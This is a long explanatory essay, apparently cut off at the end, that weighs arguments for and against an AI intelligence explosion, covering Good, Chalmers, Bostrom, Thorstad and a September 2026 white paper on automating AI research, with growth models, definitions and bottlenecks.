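# Whether an intelligence explosion is likely, and how seriously academics should study it

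## What an intelligence explosion is, and the two questions asked about it

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which artificial intelligence (AI) that improves AI speeds up progress so much that years of advances arrive in months. The idea dates from the mid-twentieth century. For decades it circulated mainly on internet forums and in popular books, and few academics studied it. In September 2026, the chief scientist of OpenAI and two of the best-known researchers in the field put their names to a paper about it.

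People often conflate two questions about an intelligence explosion: how probable it is, and whether it is plausible enough that academics should study it even if it is not probable. Neither a low nor a high probability settles whether they should study it.

### Good's argument and the loop today

The name "intelligence explosion" comes from the statistician I. J. Good. He had described the mechanism by 1959, according to *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), but the classic statement is his 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design still better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called the first such machine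 "the last invention that man need ever make".

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) filled in a step of the argument. He reasoned that a machine more intelligent than humans can design something more intelligent than the best machine humans can design. If that machine was itself designed by humans, it can therefore design something more intelligent than itself. If each machine does what it is capable of, a sequence of ever more intelligent machines follows.

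This argument doesn't specify how much better each machine is than the last, or how long each takes to build. Suppose the gains halve each time, from 10 points to 5 to 2.5 and so on. Every machine would still beat its predecessor, but the total gain would never exceed 20 points. Much of the modern dispute is about how large the gains would be and how quickly they would come.

Good pictured one machine designing another. Today the loop runs through a company's research department, where people think up changes to training methods, write the code, run experiments on large numbers of chips and train a new model with the changes that worked. AI systems already do some of this. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) lists cases in which AI found better optimisation algorithms for training neural networks, designed a more efficient way to multiply matrices, helped to write the code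 of new AI systems and ran experiments to improve them. If the new model is a better researcher than the old one, it does more of the work on the next model and does it better.

The September 2026 paper is about this version. More than twenty researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, wrote it in a personal capacity for a programme at the University of Cambridge (Stan, *The window for action may close*, 2026). A summary from GovAI, a research centre for AI governance, *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, gives figures showing that the loop is more than hypothetical. At Anthropic, AI systems completed 26 percent of internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1 percent five months earlier. Only thousands of people work on the most advanced AI, and automating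 their work could add the equivalent of millions more, because many copies of an AI system can run at once.

Researchers call this process recursive self-improvement. Ord uses the term very broadly, to include cases where humans still do almost all the work, cases where AI does all of it, and loops whose gains soon taper off as well as those that explode. This broad usage is useful because it lets us say that the process has plainly begun without implying that an intelligence explosion will ever happen.

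### What people count as an explosion

Published definitions of an intelligence explosion differ in what grows, how far it grows and how fast. A person's estimate of the probability of an intelligence explosion therefore means little unless we know what they would count as one.

Chalmers distinguishes three levels of machine intelligence. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++", or superintelligence, is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument is that AI+ will come soon after AI, and AI++ soon after AI+, unless a disaster or a decision to stop prevents it. Chalmers uses "soon after" to mean within decades, a deliberately conservative choice.

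The philosopher David Thorstad, a sceptic, uses a more demanding definition. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) argues against the hypothesis that the general intelligence of self-improving machines will grow at an accelerating rate, that this growth will continue while intelligence rises by several orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and that it will end in a break in human history, with machines controlling our fate.

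In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed AI researchers about the argument that, once AI does nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. This refers to technology in general, including drugs and batteries. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a similar threshold of a century of technological progress in less than ten years. The white paper of September 2026 has a less demanding definition, which requires years of AI progress in months or less but no change outside AI.

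Suppose an economist expects automated research to make AI progress five times faster for two years, until the easy improvements run out. Five months at that speed would deliver about two years of progress at the old pace, so she might give the white paper's explosion 70 percent. She might give the survey's version 10 percent, because clinical trials and building factories would still be slow. She might give Thorstad's version 1 percent, because she expects one jump in speed and then a slowdown, not sustained acceleration. She could give Chalmers's superintelligence even odds, because his version allows decades for it to arrive. These answers are consistent with each other. Someone who expects a slow, steady climb to superintelligence over thirty years would accept Chalmers's conclusion and reject the rest.

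The time limit alone greatly affects the estimate. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, the median respondent gave a 20 percent chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of human-level AI, and an 80 percent chance that it would do so within thirty.

### Linear, exponential and faster

"Accelerating" is the most ambiguous word in these definitions. Linear growth adds the same amount in every period. Exponential growth adds the same percentage, so the amount added keeps rising. Super-exponential growth adds a larger percentage each period. In the table, all three start at 100. The linear column gains 10 a month, and the exponential column gains 10 percent a month. The super-exponential column gains 10 percent in the first month, 20 percent in the second, 30 percent in the third and so on, a pattern that Ord uses as an example.

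| Month | Linear | Exponential | Super-exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 3 | 130 | 133 | 172 |
| 6 | 160 | 177 | 577 |
| 12 | 220 | 314 | 30,974 |

After one month nobody could tell the columns apart.

Exponential growth is not always fast. Thorstad calculates that intelligence growing at 2 percent a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, while intelligence doubling every two years would take twenty. Most writers on the intelligence explosion therefore mean something faster, usually hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity at a finite date. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which Thorstad cites, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18.

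A single equation covers most of these cases. Let A stand for the capability of AI, and suppose that its rate of increase is

dA/dt = kAᵖ

where k is a constant and the exponent p fixes how strongly present capability feeds into further gains. With p = 0 growth is linear, with p = 1 it is exponential, and with any p above 1 it is hyperbolic. Ord's complaint is that this formula hides a middle class. Growth like that in the table's last column outruns every exponential and still never reaches infinity at any date, so a rising growth rate is not the signature of a coming singularity (the mathematical term for the point at which a curve goes to infinity).

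Ord also doubts that anyone in the field expects real capability to become infinite. The claim is only that a hyperbola might fit for a while before some limit takes over. A famous 1960 model extrapolated the hyperbolic growth of world population to an infinite number of people by 2026. Thorstad uses this case to show why the word "sustained" matters so much, because it is much easier to show that something is growing explosively now than that it will continue to do so through several orders of magnitude.

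### Software, chip design and chip production

AI can improve AI through better chips and more chips, as well as through better software. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) distinguish three feedback loops in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*. In the software loop, AI improves training algorithms, data and the techniques that get more out of a finished model, even with a fixed stock of chips. In the chip-technology loop, AI does the design work of companies such as NVIDIA and TSMC, and the better chips then run better AI. The chip-production loop also needs robots, because machines build the factories that make more chips.

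The loops run at very different speeds. Training a leading model took about three months when Davidson and colleagues wrote. Introducing a new chip technology in existing factories and making a useful number of chips takes many months, and building a new factory takes years. The software loop is also likely to be the first to be fully automated, because the work is entirely virtual and AI companies have the data on how their own staff do it. So a sudden explosion would most likely be a software intelligence explosion. Someone who thinks the software loop is too weak to produce an explosion can still expect a slower one once AI takes over chip design, or both chip design and production.

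Setting aside human obstacles such as regulation, the same three authors put the chance that progress would keep accelerating after full automation at about 50 percent for software alone, 75 percent with chip technology added, and 90 percent with production added as well. Quoting any one of these figures as "the probability of an intelligence explosion" would be misleading.

Davidson and colleagues do not set a minimum speed for an intelligence explosion, because they think any threshold would be fairly arbitrary. They would even count a case without acceleration, in which replacing human researchers made progress very fast and the pace then stayed constant. Thorstad's definition excludes that case. So some, but not all, of the apparent disagreement between believers and sceptics is about what the term covers.

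### Growth of what?

Drawing these curves requires a measure of intelligence. Chalmers starts his argument by assuming one that assigns every system a value. No agreed measure exists, and Ord gives two reasons why.

People do not agree on what intelligence is. Most AI researchers test for a range of capabilities, but the computer scientist François Chollet holds that intelligence is how efficiently a system learns new ones. Even people who agreed on a list of capabilities would have to decide how much each should count.

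The less familiar problem is how to measure the growth of intelligence. Even if everyone agreed on which of any two systems was more intelligent, that would only give a ranking, and a ranking has no growth rate. Measuring growth requires a scale, and the choice of scale can change the result. In chess, players' strength is usually given in Elo points, a logarithmic scale on which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. A program that gains 100 points every year improves linearly in Elo, but its odds against a fixed opponent multiply by about 1.8 every year, which is exponential growth. Both descriptions are correct. Thorstad's "orders of magnitude" of intelligence have the same problem. Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent notion, but still asks what it could mean for AI to have become thirty-three million times more intelligent in fifty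 years.

So researchers measure other things. Economists' models mostly track software efficiency, the amount of useful work a system does with a given amount of computing power. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Efficiency can be measured in definite units, but Ord points out that in such a model the supply of labour explodes while each worker's intelligence stays fixed. Ord treats that as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself more intelligent. Efficiency also leaves out some limits on ability, since a system with unlimited computing power might still do poorly at tasks that have no clear test for a good answer.

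Benchmark indices combine many tests into one score. The Capabilities Index from the research group Epoch AI, for instance, draws on more than fifty benchmarks. Such an index is good for ranking models and spotting changes in the pace of progress, but whether its trend line is straight or curved depends partly on how its makers chose the units.

Another measure is the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability, counted in the hours a human professional would need. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates this time horizon, which has grown exponentially or perhaps faster. Ord warns against reading too much into the shape of the growth curve. The test contains only tasks of up to 16 hours, and an infinite horizon would mean only that a model was perfectly reliable at the kinds of routine computer work in the test. Such a model could still lack creativity or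 the ability to keep learning.

The white paper's measure is less affected by these difficulties than most. To say that two years of progress arrived in five months, we only need to recognise the level that the old trend would have reached in two years. That extrapolation can be wrong, but it doesn't require us to count units of intelligence.

### Likely, plausible, not ruled out

Someone might claim that an intelligence explosion will probably happen, that it is plausible enough to study, or that nobody has ruled it out. These claims sound alike but need very different support.

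Anyone who claims that an intelligence explosion will probably happen needs positive evidence that AI can take over AI research, that each round of improvement is large enough to power the next, and that nothing else holds up the process. More extreme definitions require more evidence. Thorstad regards the growth in question as extraordinary and therefore demands extraordinary evidence. On this view, it is not enough that such growth is physically possible or that the evidence fails to rule it out. That seems right as a reply to people who are confident of an explosion, since a great many other things have not been ruled out either.

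Whether the idea deserves study depends on how probable an explosion is, but also on how much is at stake, what research could find out or change, and what else the same researchers could work on. Chalmers argues that even a small chance of an event this large is reason enough to think about what forms it might take. Thorstad's case for a low credence does not refute that unless the credence is very low or the study would be useless. A proof that no law of physics forbids an explosion would not establish Chalmers's conclusion either, since the chance could still be too small to justify study.

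The documents that reach governments mostly make the middle claim. According to GovAI's summary of the white paper, preliminary evidence suggests that automated research "could" radically accelerate progress, but the summary does not forecast that it will. In January 2026 CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reported that experts had no consensus on whether AI progress was more likely to accelerate or to level off, and that extreme scenarios might be hard to detect or rule out in advance. It still recommended preparing for them. That recommendation is consistent with the uncertainty, but it rests on the stakes as much as on the odds. An academic who puts the odds at 3 percent can still want a research programme, while one who puts them at 60 percent can think the work belongs inside the companies, which have the data.

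## The case that an explosion is likely

The case for expecting an intelligence explosion has changed considerably since 2010. Philosophers used to argue from what a machine more intelligent than any human could design. The version that now reaches governments can assume less, only that AI is about as good as an expert researcher and that there are enough chips to run millions of copies of it. The older arguments are still worth reviewing because the gap in them explains why the newer one takes this form.

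### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers broke Good's argument into premises so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which step fails. With "AI+" for AI more intelligent than any human and "AI++" for superintelligence, the steps are:

1. Human-level AI will arrive before long.
2. Once it exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.

Each step includes the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or lack of interest. The term doesn't cover AI research running out of improvements to find, which would instead mean that a premise was false. The time spans are generous. "Before long" means within centuries, which is even looser than "soon after".

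Chalmers defends the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate one closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. He also argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight should be able to produce it much faster. He uses "intelligence" to mean only what a system can do, which lets him set aside the objection that a simulated brain would lack consciousness or real understanding.

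In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers gave the evolutionary argument only a supporting role, partly because Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom had pointed out that intelligence may evolve on very few planets, and that only those planets would have anyone to notice it. Progress since then supports the premise more strongly than either argument does. According to GovAI, the best AI systems now complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours to days, up from a few seconds in 2023.

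The second premise depends on how people make the first human-level AI. Chalmers asks whether the method is "extendible", meaning that its users can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not extendible, because doing it better does not produce more intelligent children. Simulating a brain more accurately doesn't help either, because even a perfect simulation would only match the original brain. Machine learning is extendible, because its users can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer, and it is the method AI companies use. Someone who rejects this premise would have to hold that human intelligence happens to lie at the limit of what is possible, or of what humans can build. Chalmers finds both unlikely.

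### The proportionality thesis

The third premise produces an explosion. Suppose the first AI+ is more intelligent than its maker by some amount δ. If each machine can build a successor at least δ more intelligent than itself, the successors will eventually exceed any given level of intelligence. AI+ would also run on much faster hardware than the brain, so these steps should take less time than the first one did.

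This works only if better machines are also sufficiently better designers. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems, so a designer that is 10 percent more intelligent can build a machine that is 10 percent more intelligent.

The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that ever smaller gains add up to a finite total. Chalmers replied that his definition of a step already rules out shrinking gains. His reply is logically correct, but it leaves open whether steps of the required size will keep occurring.

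Chalmers's argument works even if the thesis holds for only one type of AI system and for only, say, a hundred steps, provided that those steps are enough to reach superintelligence. It also works if the quantity that grows is programming ability rather than intelligence, as long as better programmers can build systems that program better still. Other abilities would then rise to the extent that they correlate with programming ability.

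He sorts the possible obstacles into three groups. Structural obstacles would stop the growth itself. Intelligence might have a ceiling not far above ours, humans might be unable to start the process, or returns might diminish. Correlation obstacles would make the explosion uninteresting, for instance if programming ability rose sharply but the ability to do science or make peace did not improve. Manifestation obstacles are the defeaters, which would keep systems from using their capacity to create more intelligent ones.

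Chalmers takes diminishing returns more seriously than any other structural obstacle. He answers that a 10 percent gain in intelligence would probably lead to all sorts of breakthroughs, and so to a next gain of well over 10 percent. As evidence, he suggests that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was fairly small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important.

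Thorstad has two objections to this example. The first is that it describes a single moment, which can't show that growth will continue. That moment was also about the most favourable Chalmers could have picked, because it came at the very beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries. The second objection is that the example confuses intelligence with skill at design. Many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was and could not have designed a computer. Restating the example purely in terms of design skill doesn't fix it, because Turing's machines had no obvious design skill, and Turing may have been vastly better at design than the average person.

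Both objections succeed against the example, but they show only that Chalmers had hardly any evidence for the thesis, not that it is false. The second has lost some of its force since 2010. Current AI systems write code and run experiments for their successors, so researchers can now study directly whether a system that is better at AI research produces a successor that is better still. The first objection still holds, because even if the latest few generations show this pattern, they are early generations, and the claim concerns a long series of them.

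The remaining argument is conditional and has one large gap. A teacher in Berkeley illustrated the gap to Chalmers with a parody. In it, a superteacher is a teacher who surpasses all existing ones. Training teachers is part of teaching, so superteachers could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Nobody expects one, because a teacher who is 10 percent better does not produce pupils who teach 10 percent better. We can't conclude anything from an argument of this form until we know the size of the gains.

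Chalmers put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at "somewhere over one-half" and said he would be surprised to see it by 2040. He gave no probability for the explosion as a whole, and claimed only a prima facie case that several important abilities will explode unless something prevents it. He thought the most likely obstacles were motivational, meaning that humans or AI systems decide not to continue.

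In his 2012 reply, Chalmers counted the views in 26 commentaries on his original paper. About four endorsed the claim that a singularity is likely, and another eleven or so leaned that way or discussed the possibility sympathetically. Three were mildly sceptical and about seven were wholly sceptical. Contributors to a symposium on the singularity are not a representative sample of any wider group. Chalmers was also disappointed that none of them had concentrated on the proportionality thesis, which he thought his arguments might largely depend on.

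### Bostrom's formula

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom replaced the chain of designers with a rate. As Thorstad presents it, the formula is

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the design effort put into improving the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is the amount of this effort needed to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. Progress is quick when there is a lot of effort or when each gain requires little of it, and an explosion needs a long period in which both are true.

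Bostrom expected effort to rise because of a "crossover" point, after which much of the work of improving the AI comes from the AI itself. He then gave five reasons to expect that gains would stay cheap:

- If the first human-level AI is a simulated brain, its makers could quickly simplify it, speed it up or simulate other people's brains.
- An AI could absorb far more content, for example the whole Library of Congress.
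- Its owners could run it on faster chips, or on more of them.
- A single clever insight about software might be all that is missing.
- An AI might cross a threshold in general reasoning, after which it could turn that reasoning to its own improvement.

Thorstad accepts that the first three may well happen but denies that they would produce an explosion. New technologies usually improve quickly at first, and Bostrom himself conceded that improvements to simulated brains might soon meet diminishing returns. Humanity already has the Library of Congress, which has helped us only to a limited extent. Thorstad considers the last two reasons restatements of the hope for an explosion, without evidence to support it.

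Some early readers had similar doubts. *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's guide to the chapter, lays out the argument step by step but says it does not seem to hold. In the discussion under the guide, a participant pointed out that extra hardware and content are gains you can make only once.

Bostrom's remaining argument is mathematical. Let I stand for intelligence, and suppose that an AI's design effort is proportional to I. If recalcitrance is constant, I grows at a rate proportional to itself. This is exponential growth, and it might be slow. Bostrom gets hyperbolic growth by supposing that recalcitrance falls in proportion to 1/I. The rate of growth is then proportional to I², which is the case p = 2 of the earlier equation.

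Moore's law, the historical doubling of chip capacity roughly every two years, supports that supposition. If a steady human effort has been doubling the capacity of AI every 18 months, each doubling adds twice as many units of capacity as the one before for the same effort. The effort needed per unit must therefore be falling in inverse proportion to capacity (as 1/I).

Thorstad replies that neither half of this matches the record. The research effort needed to keep Moore's law going rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, so the effort was not steady. The 33-million-fold growth was in transistor counts, which Thorstad does not count as a gain in intelligence.

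One of these two corrections matters far more than the other. If capacity doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, it grew about three-million-fold. Even with effort up eighteenfold, adding one unit of capacity at the end took roughly 1/160,000 of the effort it required at the start. With that change, Bostrom's formula still gives hyperbolic growth, with an exponent of about 1.8 instead of 2. The rise in effort therefore hardly affects his conclusion, and Thorstad's reply depends on the other point, that a machine with a million times the capacity is not a million times better as a designer. If intelligence rose by equal steps each year while effort rose eighteenfold, each step took eighteen times as much effort by the end, and the formula no longer predicts an explosion.

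Chalmers's argument has the same gap. Both arguments depend on how much better a designer becomes as the quantity being improved increases, and there is no agreed scale of intelligence for measuring this.

### Counting researchers instead of measuring intelligence

One way to avoid the problem is to count how many AI researchers the chips can run, rather than ask how intelligent each machine is. That number doubles whenever software efficiency doubles. It then looks reasonable to assume, as Bostrom does, that design effort grows in proportion to the thing being improved, at least when we measure effort by the number of researchers.

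The idea long predates current AI systems. Chalmers mentions that Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, discussed in 1985 what might be called a "population explosion" of artificial AI researchers. Chalmers used the idea in 2012 to argue that even if humans are near the limit of how clever an algorithm can be, larger numbers and higher speed could produce something close to superintelligence. He imagined a being that achieves in one second what the Manhattan Project's hundreds of geniuses achieved in five years.

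This is the main argument of the white paper of 28 September 2026. Its first author is Alan Chan of GovAI, and its 22 authors also include Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, the philosopher Hilary Greaves and the economist Anton Korinek. The mechanism is that AI systems enlarge the research workforce as they get better and faster at research, and this workforce produces better AI systems, which enlarge it again.

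The paper estimates the size of the workforce by dividing the number of tokens (fragments of words) a company's chips can produce in a day by the number that one researcher-day of work requires. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours, so OpenAI's capacity corresponds to about 20 million researchers. Allowing for a tenfold error either way gives 2 million to 200 million, which is why the main text says "at least millions".

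The estimate assumes that AI as good as a top researcher will cost no more to run than today's systems. It also includes capacity that now serves paying customers. Even if a company gave only a tenth of that capacity to research, the low end of the estimate would still be 200,000 AI researchers, compared with the few thousand human researchers that leading companies employ.

The paper suggests that so many extra researchers would make a difference because AI progress would slow dramatically if today's researchers were ten times fewer or ten times slower. That slowdown is plausible, but it is weaker support than it seems, because losing nine-tenths of a team can be crippling even where the members of a team ten times as large would mostly get in each other's way.

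The stronger part of the argument is about how fast a fully automated workforce would grow. The price of a given level of AI performance has been falling between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. At those rates, the workforce would grow a hundredfold in between eight months and just over two years, though cheaper hardware accounts for some of the fall in price. The number of US researchers took seven decades to grow that much.

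Other technologies have fed back into their own development without exploding. Better chips, for example, have long powered better tools for chip design. According to the white paper, AI differs in how much of the work it could take over. As long as humans do part of the research, they limit its pace, and each advance in AI speeds up only the part that AI does. As that part grows, each advance speeds up more of the research.

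### Five weeks for a year of progress

The white paper's most widely repeated figure, that a year of progress at today's pace might happen in about five weeks, comes from a worked example in the supplementary material.

The example starts at full automation and uses an average value above 1, taken from earlier studies, for r, the returns to research. With that value, each doubling of software quality takes about 76 percent as long as the one before. Software improvements currently double training efficiency roughly every 4.5 months. If the first doubling takes that long, the next takes about 3.4 months, then 2.6, and so on. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as it is now, fast enough to fit a year of progress at today's pace into about five weeks.

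Nine doublings would take a little over 40 months at today's pace, so fitting them into 17 months requires progress to average only about two and a half times its present speed. Almost all of the explosion comes in the last few months, when the assumptions have to hold furthest from anything researchers have observed. The example leaves out limits on computing power and data. According to the paper, the result holds only if r stays at its estimated level and no other bottleneck emerges, and r must eventually fall below 1 because physics limits how good software can get.

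They name four things that could weaken or prevent an explosion, and they are not equally confident about them:

- **Diminishing returns.** The evidence suggests that these would not prevent an explosion, but the data are limited and the models stylised.
- **Computing power and data.** The evidence on computing power is mixed. If useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the available data suggest that software alone cannot produce an explosion, and nobody knows whether they do. Data are a constraint that varies by field. AI can test changes to software quickly and learn from the results, but in biology it may have to wait for slow and costly experiments.
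- **Tasks that resist automation.** The evidence is indirect and mostly theoretical. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, a 2026 economic model by Korinek, Tom Davidson and two others, gives conditions under which automating research overcomes diminishing returns, partly because higher output pays for more research. It does not establish that the conditions hold, and the white paper's authors say they have no data on which tasks will stay hard to automate.
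- **Slow processes.** Training runs can take three months or more. The authors have no direct evidence on how much this would hold things up. Companies might get round it by improving the same model repeatedly after its initial training, but it is unclear how far that can go.

The paper concludes that there is "a coherent pathway" to an explosion that is consistent with the existing evidence. This is a modest claim, since much of the evidence consistent with an explosion is also consistent with a burst of progress that fades. The paper adds that automation has not yet raised productivity enough to set off an explosion, but that newer systems are probably getting close.

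The white paper makes a much firmer claim about automation than about an explosion. It says that AI is on track to take over most AI research and development within a few years, and possibly all of it, but only that this could lead to an explosion.

### Who says "likely"

The main statements of the case differ both in strength and in what they predict.

| Source | What it predicts | How strongly |
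|---|---|---|
| Chalmers | Superintelligence within centuries | Will happen absent defeaters; no overall probability |
| Bostrom | A rise to superintelligence in anything from minutes to years | Likely; a slower rise not excluded |
| *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | A century of technological progress in a decade | Likely |
| Davidson and colleagues | Progress that keeps accelerating through software alone after full automation | About 50 percent |
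| White paper | Years of AI progress in months or less | Could happen |

The boldest current statement is in the newsletter that announced *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. The newsletter says that a century of progress in a decade "looks likely even under conservative assumptions", and that the acceleration may well begin before 2030. It notes that the amount of thinking AI models can do is growing more than twentyfold a year. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* itself opens more cautiously, with "a serious chance" that AI far smarter than humans will arrive within the coming decade.

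A more direct forerunner of the white paper is Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, which Daniel Eth and Davidson wrote in 2025. They concluded that bottlenecks will slow AI progress but that plausible workarounds "may allow" an explosion anyway. Both also co-wrote the white paper, which uses almost the same wording.

Press accounts did not always keep this qualification. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers, executives warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, reported the authors as saying that self-improving models "will create" an explosion, and mentioned only further down that they consider one far from certain. Stan, writing the same day, kept "could". A Chinese report, *"AI Godfather" Hinton's First RSI Paper* (Dong, 2026), gave the five-week figure in its headline without the condition that returns stay high and no bottleneck appears. Dong also quotes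 a 3 October post in which Hinton says that the idea is old, and that many leading researchers have only recently come to believe it might happen soon.

The joint paper says that an intelligence explosion could happen, but it doesn't show how likely each of the twenty-two people who signed it thinks that is. Some may think it probable and others improbable. Davidson, one of the twenty-two, has publicly put the chance of an explosion from software alone at about even.

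## The case that an explosion is unlikely

Thorstad has made the most detailed case against an intelligence explosion, in a paper published in *Philosophical Studies* (online 2024, print 2025). Earlier critics mostly attacked the concept of general intelligence or denied that machines would reach human level soon. Thorstad sets both objections aside and gives five reasons to doubt that self-improving AI would keep accelerating until it was orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

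Thorstad called the growth assumptions "implausible" in a 2022 working paper, but used the weaker "undersupported" in the published version. A claim can lack support without being improbable. For example, nobody has evidence that the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the chance that it is even is still one half. Thorstad's argument therefore shows that an explosion is unlikely only if its probability was low to begin with.

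### How extraordinary is the claim?

Thorstad starts by giving an intelligence explosion a low probability, on the principle that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. By "extraordinary" Thorstad means improbable before anyone looks at the specific evidence. Growth would have to continue until machines exceed people in intelligence by as much as people exceed mice. Thorstad thinks advocates need to give "many excellent reasons" to expect that, and that our credence should stay low until they do.

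A commenter on *Summary*, an online digest of the paper, replied by citing David Roodman (2020), which suggests that the world economy has grown hyperbolically over the long run. If so, a forecast that the pattern will roughly continue is hardly extraordinary. But world population also grew hyperbolically until the 1960s and then stopped doing so, and the growth rate of the world economy hasn't risen since about then either. Acceleration can last for centuries, but the long record doesn't show that growth will accelerate again now.

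A better reply is that the low prior depends on Thorstad's definition. That definition includes several conditions, from sustained acceleration to machines controlling our fate, and each extra condition lowers the probability that all of them hold. The white paper's definition requires much less. In its worked example, nine doublings of software quality, a 512-fold gain, are enough. If each doubling let the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, a company would end up with 512 times as many, none more intelligent than the first. That would be an explosion by the white paper's definition but not by Thorstad's.

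So someone could accept Thorstad's low prior and still think the white paper's version quite likely. Thorstad allows for this in a footnote, where he sets aside "a variety of weaker economic claims" as contentious but worth serious consideration. Ord adds a reason to doubt the extreme version. Growth towards infinity at a finite date is harder to get than recent economic models suggest, because it requires the time for each turn of the loop to shrink rapidly towards zero, which less extreme kinds of acceleration don't.

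### Would a short explosion matter?

Thorstad's definition also requires the growth to be sustained. A commenter under *Summary* asked why, since a few days of explosive growth might be enough. Someone defending the paper answered that acceleration that soon fades would resemble world population growth between 1800 and 2000, which was impressive but hardly a break in history comparable to crossing the event horizon of a black hole. The commenter replied that the break comes when people stop being the most intelligent agents in the world, regardless of how growth proceeds afterwards.

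For most practical purposes the commenter is right. World population grew from about one billion to about six billion in those two centuries, and the later slowdown has not undone the effects. If AI progress ran at ten times its present speed for a year and then stopped, people would still have to cope with ten years of advances in one. The effects depend on how high the curve is when it flattens, and we can't infer that height from a general expectation that growth curves flatten.

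*What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, a philosopher's response to the recent criticism, takes a similar position. It treats the most extreme scenarios as highly improbable, but finds it credible that self-improvement could change AI capabilities quickly enough to matter for safety.

### Ideas get harder to find

Thorstad argues that research gets harder as the easy discoveries are made, just as fishing in a pond gets harder once the easy fish are caught. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. Developed countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60 percent between 1971 and 1991, yet growth in crop yields per acre fell by 15 percent. Chip research needed the eighteenfold rise in effort that Thorstad also cites in his argument against Bostrom.

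AI systems that do research might escape part of this problem, because they can hold far more knowledge than human scientists, who need ever longer to learn what their predecessors found out. But Thorstad points out that easy discoveries are scarce no matter who does the research. Even a small decline in productivity becomes a large one when it compounds over many rounds of self-improvement.

Few advocates would deny this, but they argue that rising difficulty slows progress only if research effort fails to keep up. Better AI software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, whereas a new drug doesn't create more drug researchers. Suppose each doubling of software efficiency doubles the research workforce. If the next doubling takes 50 percent more work than the last, it will take 25 percent less time. If it takes 150 percent more work, it will take 25 percent more time.

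The chip example is surprisingly mild compared with these numbers. Chip capacity doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, so an eighteenfold rise in effort means that each doubling took only about 14 percent more work than the one before. Difficulty that rose this slowly would not stop a loop in which each doubling also doubled the workforce. Thorstad's evidence of diminishing returns is therefore compatible with an explosion. It doesn't show that one will happen, because AI software could easily be a harder problem than chips, and extra researchers may have too little computing power for their experiments. The outcome depends on whether the workforce or the difficulty grows faster. *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (Naam, 2026) argues the sceptical side.

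Developments up to 2026 have not refuted the premise that ideas get harder to find. AI software has improved very quickly, but companies have also devoted far more people and chips to it, so each unit of effort may still achieve less than it used to.

### Bottlenecks and physical limits

A process can also stall because one part of it can't speed up. In an example Thorstad borrows from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues, nine-tenths of a computation can go faster and the remaining tenth can't, so the whole computation can never become more than ten times faster. Thorstad expects AI development to have such parts, particularly in hardware, where people have to mine materials, build factories and generate electricity. It isn't plausible that all of these become thousands of times more efficient overnight.

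The arithmetic is correct, but a tenfold speed-up is still large, and the white paper's five-week figure is based on it. The example therefore rules out acceleration through many orders of magnitude but permits an explosion in the weaker sense. The limit would be lower if more of the work couldn't be sped up, falling to threefold if that part were a third of the total. The example doesn't show how large that part is or whether companies can work around it, which are questions for economic models and measurements.

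One of Thorstad's reasons for expecting bottlenecks now looks weak. Thorstad suggested that after decades of work on algorithms and neural networks, computer scientists might already be close to the best achievable performance. But training efficiency still doubles every few months, and AI has found better algorithms even for matrix multiplication, one of the most studied operations in computing. Software progress may have a limit, but the field was evidently not close to it in 2024.

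Thorstad's examples of physical limits come mostly from chips. Packing more transistors into the same area puts more energy through it, and eventually the circuit overheats. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, so quantum effects start to interfere. New chip factories also cost billions of dollars. Thorstad infers that any route to better AI will eventually run into similar obstacles.

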